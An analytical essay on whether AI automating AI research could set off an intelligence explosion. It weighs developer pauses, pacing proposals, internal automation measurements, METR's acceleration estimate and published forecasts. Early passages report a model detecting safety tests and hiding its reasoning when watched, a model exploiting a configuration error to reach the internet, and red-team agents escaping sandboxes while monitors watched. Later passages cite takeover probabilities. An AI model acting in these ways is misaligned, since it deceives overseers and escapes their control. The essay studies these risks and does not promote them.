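In August, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was in a safety test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company's promise to stop at some level of danger does little if nobody can tell when a system has reached that level.

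OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, reported that training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

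During this pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. This supports Omohundro's view that capable systems can get around barriers, but it isn't evidence of a drive to do so, because people had given them the task. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Barriers may therefore still be useful if people watch them and are prepared to shut a system down.

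The pauses show that a developer can interrupt its most important work at considerable expense, but not that it would stop for long. Both ended within weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when its precautions were good enough. By 19 November, seven weeks after training resumed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195*.

Competition makes a longer pause difficult. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to be the first to do it. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, discussed how the industry's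 competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. If each company's willingness to stop depends on the others, an agreement that bound all of them could help bring about a slowdown, because it would remove the main reason each has for continuing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for slowing AI development but not halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe this was impossible.

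The second essay proposes a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The company has also delayed the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

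A waiting period lengthens the generation time. If one round of improvement took six months, a 14-day wait would make it about 8% longer, and a 90-day wait about 50% longer. If AI later cut the rest of the round to almost nothing, the 90-day wait would work like the three-month minimum in Solomonoff's example, where computing speed still grew sixteenfold a year. As long as everyone obeyed, the wait would rule out a long chain of improvements within a few days, but waiting periods alone would slow a rise to transhuman level without preventing it. Amodei also proposes safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and a government power to block unsafe models. Those could hold progress back for as long as no system passed.

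Some critics want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even the safety standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate", and complains that Anthropic's attempt to lead the race induces others to race.

A US law would not bind developers in other countries, and a ban would have to last for decades to defeat the careful version of the inevitability claim. If each year brought a 5% chance that someone would successfully break a worldwide ban, the ban would have about a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. If the chance of getting such a ban were only one in four, the chance of getting one that lasted 30 years would be about 5%. These figures are illustrative, and a serious accident could make a ban much more likely than it is now.

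## What do measurements of AI research by AI show?

The growth models show what conditions would make AI progress accelerate by itself, but not how close today's systems are to meeting them. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research their own AI systems do. These figures leave little doubt that AI is speeding up AI research. By the best estimate so far, Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had up to late 2025, mostly because it used AI. A rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and computing power.

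### The work that AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Later figures are higher. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Between July and September, engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. This multiple is not quite comparable with the earlier one, because it is an average, which a few people running very many agents can raise without changing what a typical engineer does.

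Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is good evidence that AI now outperforms people at one part of research, though one where timing the code is enough to tell whether an attempt has worked. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

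Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the human's choice. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons in April 2026, while the best model of November 2025 had won 51%. The selection of moments favoured the models, since the human had chosen poorly every time. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

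In another project, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

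In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where the AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

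The 26% is a share of work, not a measure of speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would speed up research further, but the index does not measure by how much.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Of the tasks the agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

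Outside researchers have found a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, although a highly rated idea may not work. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who examined four attempts at autonomous research by AI in 2026 and found weaknesses in judgement and execution. In the companies' own tests, models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they seldom solved complex debugging problems.

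### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out. AI could write most of the code while total output hardly rose, so a 90% share does not imply that research goes ten times faster.

Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they did not bring its next model four years closer.

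People also have to direct the agents and check their work. By August, agents directed by Anthropic employees were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked, according to an internal study the company published in October. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything the agents produced could have taken more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same study.

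OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in mid-August. That figure, too, measures running time, not useful results. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in the same month, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the bottleneck, and overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

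### How much faster is the research?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and added that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

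METR's survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools had made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the study is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

Anthropic's official assessment of the speedup was well below its staff's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

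The most informative estimate comes from METR's study at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought growth in computing power did not explain the change and credited about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

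If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 2, the pace without it would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in August that the gain was less than twofold.

| What the figure measures | Who measured it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average code per engineer per day, July to September 2026 compared with 2024 | Anthropic | More than 45 times |
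| Typical engineer's code per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | Anthropic | 8 times |
| Researchers' own estimates of their output with and without AI, March 2026 | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| Speed of research with and without AI, August 2026 | Anthropic | Less than 2 times |
| Pace of progress, October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR | About 2 times |

The gains are smaller on measures that track AI progress more directly. An estimate of the feedback loop's strength based on the figures for code would be many times too high.

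Readers must take much of METR's estimate on trust. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential material from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate may also exaggerate the improvement, because it relies partly on tests with easily checked answers and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR had far better access than other outsiders, and even the low end of its range is faster than the old pace. A doubling of speed is also different from self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research twice as fast and later improvements added no more speed, progress would continue at the new pace.

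### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating. They rewrote their elasticity condition as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the Jones equation. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, so 1% more research effort improves algorithms by 1%.

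The effect of algorithms on capability was estimated with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Among past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time the computing power used for training grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The estimate assumes that making algorithms more efficient raises the score as much as increasing computing power by the same percentage, so algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points.

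They had almost no evidence on how much a more capable model helps research, so they calculated how large this effect would have to be. Acceleration sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. At 15%, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points, which makes research about 1% more productive, and this leads to another 1% improvement in algorithms. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

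The estimate of the actual effect starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's researchers had since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A gain of 15% per point would have made research more than nine times as productive.

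Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation, with good reason. The fourfold gain is the researchers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. That estimate is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the difference between two other models. If the real gain were twofold, the result would be about 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for people's output would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

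Another problem is that 9% could be too low for the present, because it is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably rising. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.3 times as productive and the next eight tripled that. The average would still be about 9% per point, but the gain over the last eight points would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold.

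The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows what each estimate of that speed would imply if research effort still tripled every year and the 6.5 were correct.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

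With the highest estimate, 9% would already be above the threshold. But the threshold could also be higher than 15%. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is some evidence that progress was not yet accelerating by itself in mid-2026, but the gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

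### A sceptical review from late 2025

Some critics deny that anything like the process Good described has begun. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been "exactly zero instances" of it sixty years after Good's paper, and argues that no AI system had ever improved itself autonomously for long. In every experiment, according to El Louadi, the gains were modest and levelled off after one or two cycles.

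That claim still holds for full autonomy. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked at AL5, and OpenAI's staff still decide which ideas to pursue. But recursive self-improvement in the broad sense can include people, and METR's estimate suggests that such a loop now substantially affects the pace of progress.

El Louadi also points out that human researchers devised every major advance in AI model design between 2023 and 2025. The 2026 figures hardly affect this argument. Anthropic's agents designed their own experiments on supervising stronger models, which goes against his view that humans control every stage, but people chose the problem. Anthropic replies that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research considerably without inventing a new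 design, though progress might eventually need one.

His argument that progress had been smooth, with no sign of acceleration, has held up least well. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete about half the time has been doubling roughly every four months, rather than every seven months as it did earlier. This means that progress sped up, though it does not show why. His evidence on this point was also weak, because he drew his progress curve by combining the growth of computing power with a fixed rule for how much computing power improves a model. Such a curve cannot show an acceleration that comes from better research.

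Finally, El Louadi argues that progress keeps getting more expensive. He reports that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The rise in spending is better evidence, and it has continued. Anthropic's staff, for example, grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. But, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued, diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration.

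He concludes that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. It should, but only slightly, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research. The years since machines could do some of it are much more informative, but there have been very few.

### From today's systems to a general AI

All these figures describe systems that depend on people for some of the most important parts of research. A general AI could do those parts too. If human judgement is now the main bottleneck, an AI that didn't need it could raise the pace by far more than past improvements suggest. For example, if agents now spent 80% of their time waiting for people and a general AI never had to wait, the same number of agents could do five times as much work.

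Progress might still not be five times as fast, because a shortage of computing power could delay the agents' experiments. Current gains are also largest where success is easy to check, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that autonomous work on optimising algorithms may quickly reach diminishing returns.

The calibration cannot settle this either. Its value for the return to research comes from a period of steady growth in which people did most of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the method to hold if self-improvement disrupts that steady growth. Their 9% estimate is the average effect of moving from one assistant to a better one. Replacing an assistant with a system that needs no human direction might have a much larger effect per point, or a smaller one if computing power had become the bottleneck.

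Better data could narrow the range before a general AI exists. Companies could publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomised trials of how much a more capable model helps researchers. Repeating these trials with each new model would show whether the effect per point is still rising, which matters more for an intelligence explosion than the size of the effect in any one year. For now, the evidence covers about two years at two companies, which is too little to support near-certainty about a long series of improvements. But it gives no reason to treat the chance as negligible, since the feedback that the probability claim requires already exists and seems to be getting stronger.

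## How likely do people think it is, and on what grounds?

Researchers and forecasters have put the chance of an intelligence explosion, or of some step towards one, at from 6% to more than 50%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the events, deadlines and assumptions in the questions.

### Surveys and forecasts

The oldest series of answers comes from AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. It asks them how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In 2016, 29% called it likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2023 the shares were 29%, 24% and 47%. Both surveys predate the AI agents that now do much of the work at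 Anthropic and OpenAI, so they are mainly of historical interest. The argument is also only that the feedback "could" speed up progress this much, so a respondent could accept it and still doubt that this will happen.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden asked a narrower question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and estimated how much AI would then improve through better software alone. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

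The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance that AI would build a successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz is slightly less confident in *Quickly,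 There's No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

In a November 2026 podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), two guests estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. In another interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

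Redwood Research's earlier post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the lowest figure, a probability of about 6% that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Before giving this estimate, the post specifies what Anthropic's own prediction of such a system would have to mean for anyone to be able to check it.

| Who | Event | Condition | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
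| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Argument that technological progress could become over 10 times as fast in under 5 years is broadly correct | AI does nearly all research and development | None | 29% likely or quite likely, 24% about even, 47% unlikely or quite unlikely |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Over 3 years of AI progress within 1 year | AI research fully automated | None | About 60% |
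| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Over 10 years of AI progress within 1 year | AI research fully automated | None | About 20% |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI successor built with no human involvement | None reported | By 2027; by end of 2028 | About 30%; roughly 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | In 2027 | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Presumably the same | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
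| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | None stated | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, reported by Patel | Explosion giving AIs above any human expert | None stated | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | Explosion giving AIs above any human expert | None stated | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Christiano, reported by Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Nothing slows development | Within a year of November 2026 | 1 in 3 |
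| Redwood Research | "Powerful AI" | None stated | By early 2027 | About 6% |

### Why most of these numbers cannot be compared

Automating research, accelerating progress and reaching transhuman level are different events. A company could replace all its researchers with AI and progress hardly any faster, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. Progress can also speed up while people remain in charge, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. And it could be ten times as fast for a year, then stall well below transhuman level.

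Forecasters disagree about how closely these events follow one another. Mowshowitz writes that an AI able to take over AI research would quickly lead to one that can do everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI able to replace human research labour "would probably" compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The AI Impacts question is also about technology in general, which depends on laboratories and factories as well as AI.

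Some well-known forecasts are about AI's level of ability or the risk of a takeover, not about an intelligence explosion or automated research. Fortune (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to match Albert Einstein within about twenty years, though "Maybe not in the next few years". AI might reach that level whether or not it does much of the research itself. Christiano's other widely quoted figure, in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is something like even odds of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

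Deadlines matter just as much. Erdil gives an 80% chance of no explosion before 2029, but his median date for full automation is 2040, so most of that 80% may reflect an expectation that automation will come later, not doubt that it would lead to an explosion. If, for illustration, he gave AI research a 25% chance of being fully automated before 2029, his 20% chance of an explosion would imply that one follows automation four times out of five.

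The inevitability claim assumes that a general AI exists, so forecasts that also depend on when one arrives are poor tests of it. The AI Impacts question and Davidson and Houlden's estimates come closest, because both assume that the research is already automated. Neither supports near-certainty, but neither tests the claim directly, since ten years of progress in one year might still leave AI short of transhuman level, and slower progress might get there later.

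### The paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a joint assessment of the evidence by 22 authors, including Hinton, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, "and possibly all of it". They say preliminary evidence suggests that this could set off an explosion, but they give no probability. Clark's 60% is his own estimate, and it is for a different event.

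Part of the case is the number of researchers that AI could supply. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, per day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. It also doesn't estimate how many of those researchers would have useful experiments to run.

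Chan and colleagues then estimate how quickly such a workforce could speed up progress. They average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 in the Jones equation. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then, software is more than 350 times as efficient.

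A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Ord's version of the equation, λ cannot exceed 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β lengthens the 17 months to about 23. This is still very fast, so the more serious doubt is about the ratio. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and that some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on that growth.

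The authors acknowledge that little is known about the other obstacles. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, though AI can learn from its own attempts in fields where it can check the results. The authors have no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that fits the evidence. This establishes that an explosion is possible but not that it is likely, a distinction Goertzel pressed on the Singularity Institute in 2010.

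They also judged that AI's contribution to research had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but was probably getting close. They based this on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which predates METR's November study.

### How to build an estimate

Someone who wants a number can break the event into steps and multiply:

P(explosion) = P(full automation) × P(sufficient returns, given automation) × P(no binding bottleneck, given both) × P(no halt, given all three)

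Here "sufficient returns" means that extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the four values for an explosion by 2040 are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.14, or 14%. Raising every value by 0.1 gives 26%, and lowering them all by the same amount gives 7%, so modest disagreements at each step produce an almost fourfold difference in the answer.

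Each value must be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. People often estimate the steps separately and multiply the estimates as if the steps were independent. But sufficient returns and freedom from bottlenecks probably have a common cause, such as whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and that each of the two steps has an 80% chance if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34, instead of the 0.25 we would get if they were independent. The final product then rises to 19%.

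Success at one step can also make another less likely. Faster AI improvement may alarm governments more, so the chance of no halt might be 0.5 if every other step had succeeded. That would lower the 19% to 12%.

Multiplying the chances of the four steps gives 14%, but those steps only lead to a sharp acceleration and don't ensure that it lasts until AI reaches transhuman level. If the chance of its lasting that long were one half, the total would fall to 7%. The steps also cover only improvement through software, and AI could speed up its own progress by designing better chips and automating the factories that make them. If this had a 10% chance of reaching transhuman level in the cases where software did not, it would raise the total to 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.10, or about 16%.

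| Version of the illustrative estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Four steps, multiplied as first stated | 14% |
| Returns and bottlenecks have a common cause | 19% |
| The same, and rapid progress makes a halt more likely | 12% |
| Four steps plus the step from acceleration to transhuman level | 7% |
| The same five steps, plus a route through hardware | 16% |

The method can be biased in either direction. A sceptic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and treating them as independent. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, multiply to about 11%. An enthusiast can make the outcome look more likely by leaving out difficult steps, as the 2010 estimate of 35% did with the size of the improvement, or by adding routes without checking whether one obstacle would block them all.

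### How much weight the judgements deserve

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods in November, and the results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as their biggest single source. One method kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, and others extended trends in what Anthropic had published or its staff had reported. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, most of the results will be wrong in the same direction.

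METR warned that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot check the finding that bears most directly on the third factor in the product.

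Readers who accept METR's estimate can still draw different conclusions from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She reasons that AI capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. To double overall progress, AI must therefore have made researchers perhaps ten times as fast. This shows how much AI can already do, but it also suggests that a tenfold gain in labour produced only a twofold gain in pace. If that relationship holds, further acceleration will need enormous further gains in labour. The extrapolation assumes that AI will supply these gains, which it might well do.

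Ramez Naam disputes the trend lines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both accounts could be right about the companies they cover.

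Many of the people giving these numbers have something at stake. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports leading developers' claims that machines have begun to accelerate their own evolution, and such claims can impress investors. Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock-market listing ever when METR's study came out, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Yet Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, responded that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up its research. The AI Futures Project is campaigning for a pause, and its November post argues for one alongside its forecast. These motives are a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but they do not all bias forecasts in the same direction. Christiano's recent alarm also goes against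 his earlier position, since he long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Past forecasts have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while his group was writing its scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026, progress was faster than the new model had predicted, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead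 (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later they were surprised again. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the speed-up they now infer from METR's study had less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also guessed too low, expecting AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but when a group's central date moves by years in each direction within twenty months, its next date could easily move as far.

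Short-term forecasts can help show whose judgement to trust. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks in 2025. Where people with different timelines disagree about next year's results, researchers can score their predictions long before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. This works less well for people like Naam, who expect benchmark scores to rise but doubt that they mean much.

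None of these sources supports a probability near 0 or near 1 that a general AI, once built, would lead to transhuman AI. Redwood Research's 6% was for a deadline that was close when the post appeared. About a quarter of the AI Impacts respondents chose the lowest answer, which covered 0% to 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but the figure Patel reports for him is only "higher than 50%".

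## How does each claim affect the case for AI risk work?

Anyone deciding which AI risks to work on has to consider both the danger of an intelligence explosion and the danger from AI that never explodes. If people build general AI, the total risk is

risk = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0

where p is the chance that general AI leads to an explosion, q1 is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and q0 is the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Someone who believes the inevitability claim sets p at or close to 100%. The probability claim allows any value that isn't negligible, and the published forecasts leave a wide range open.

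Suppose, for illustration, that q1 is 30% and q0 is 3%.

| Chance of an explosion (p) | Risk from an explosion | Risk without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

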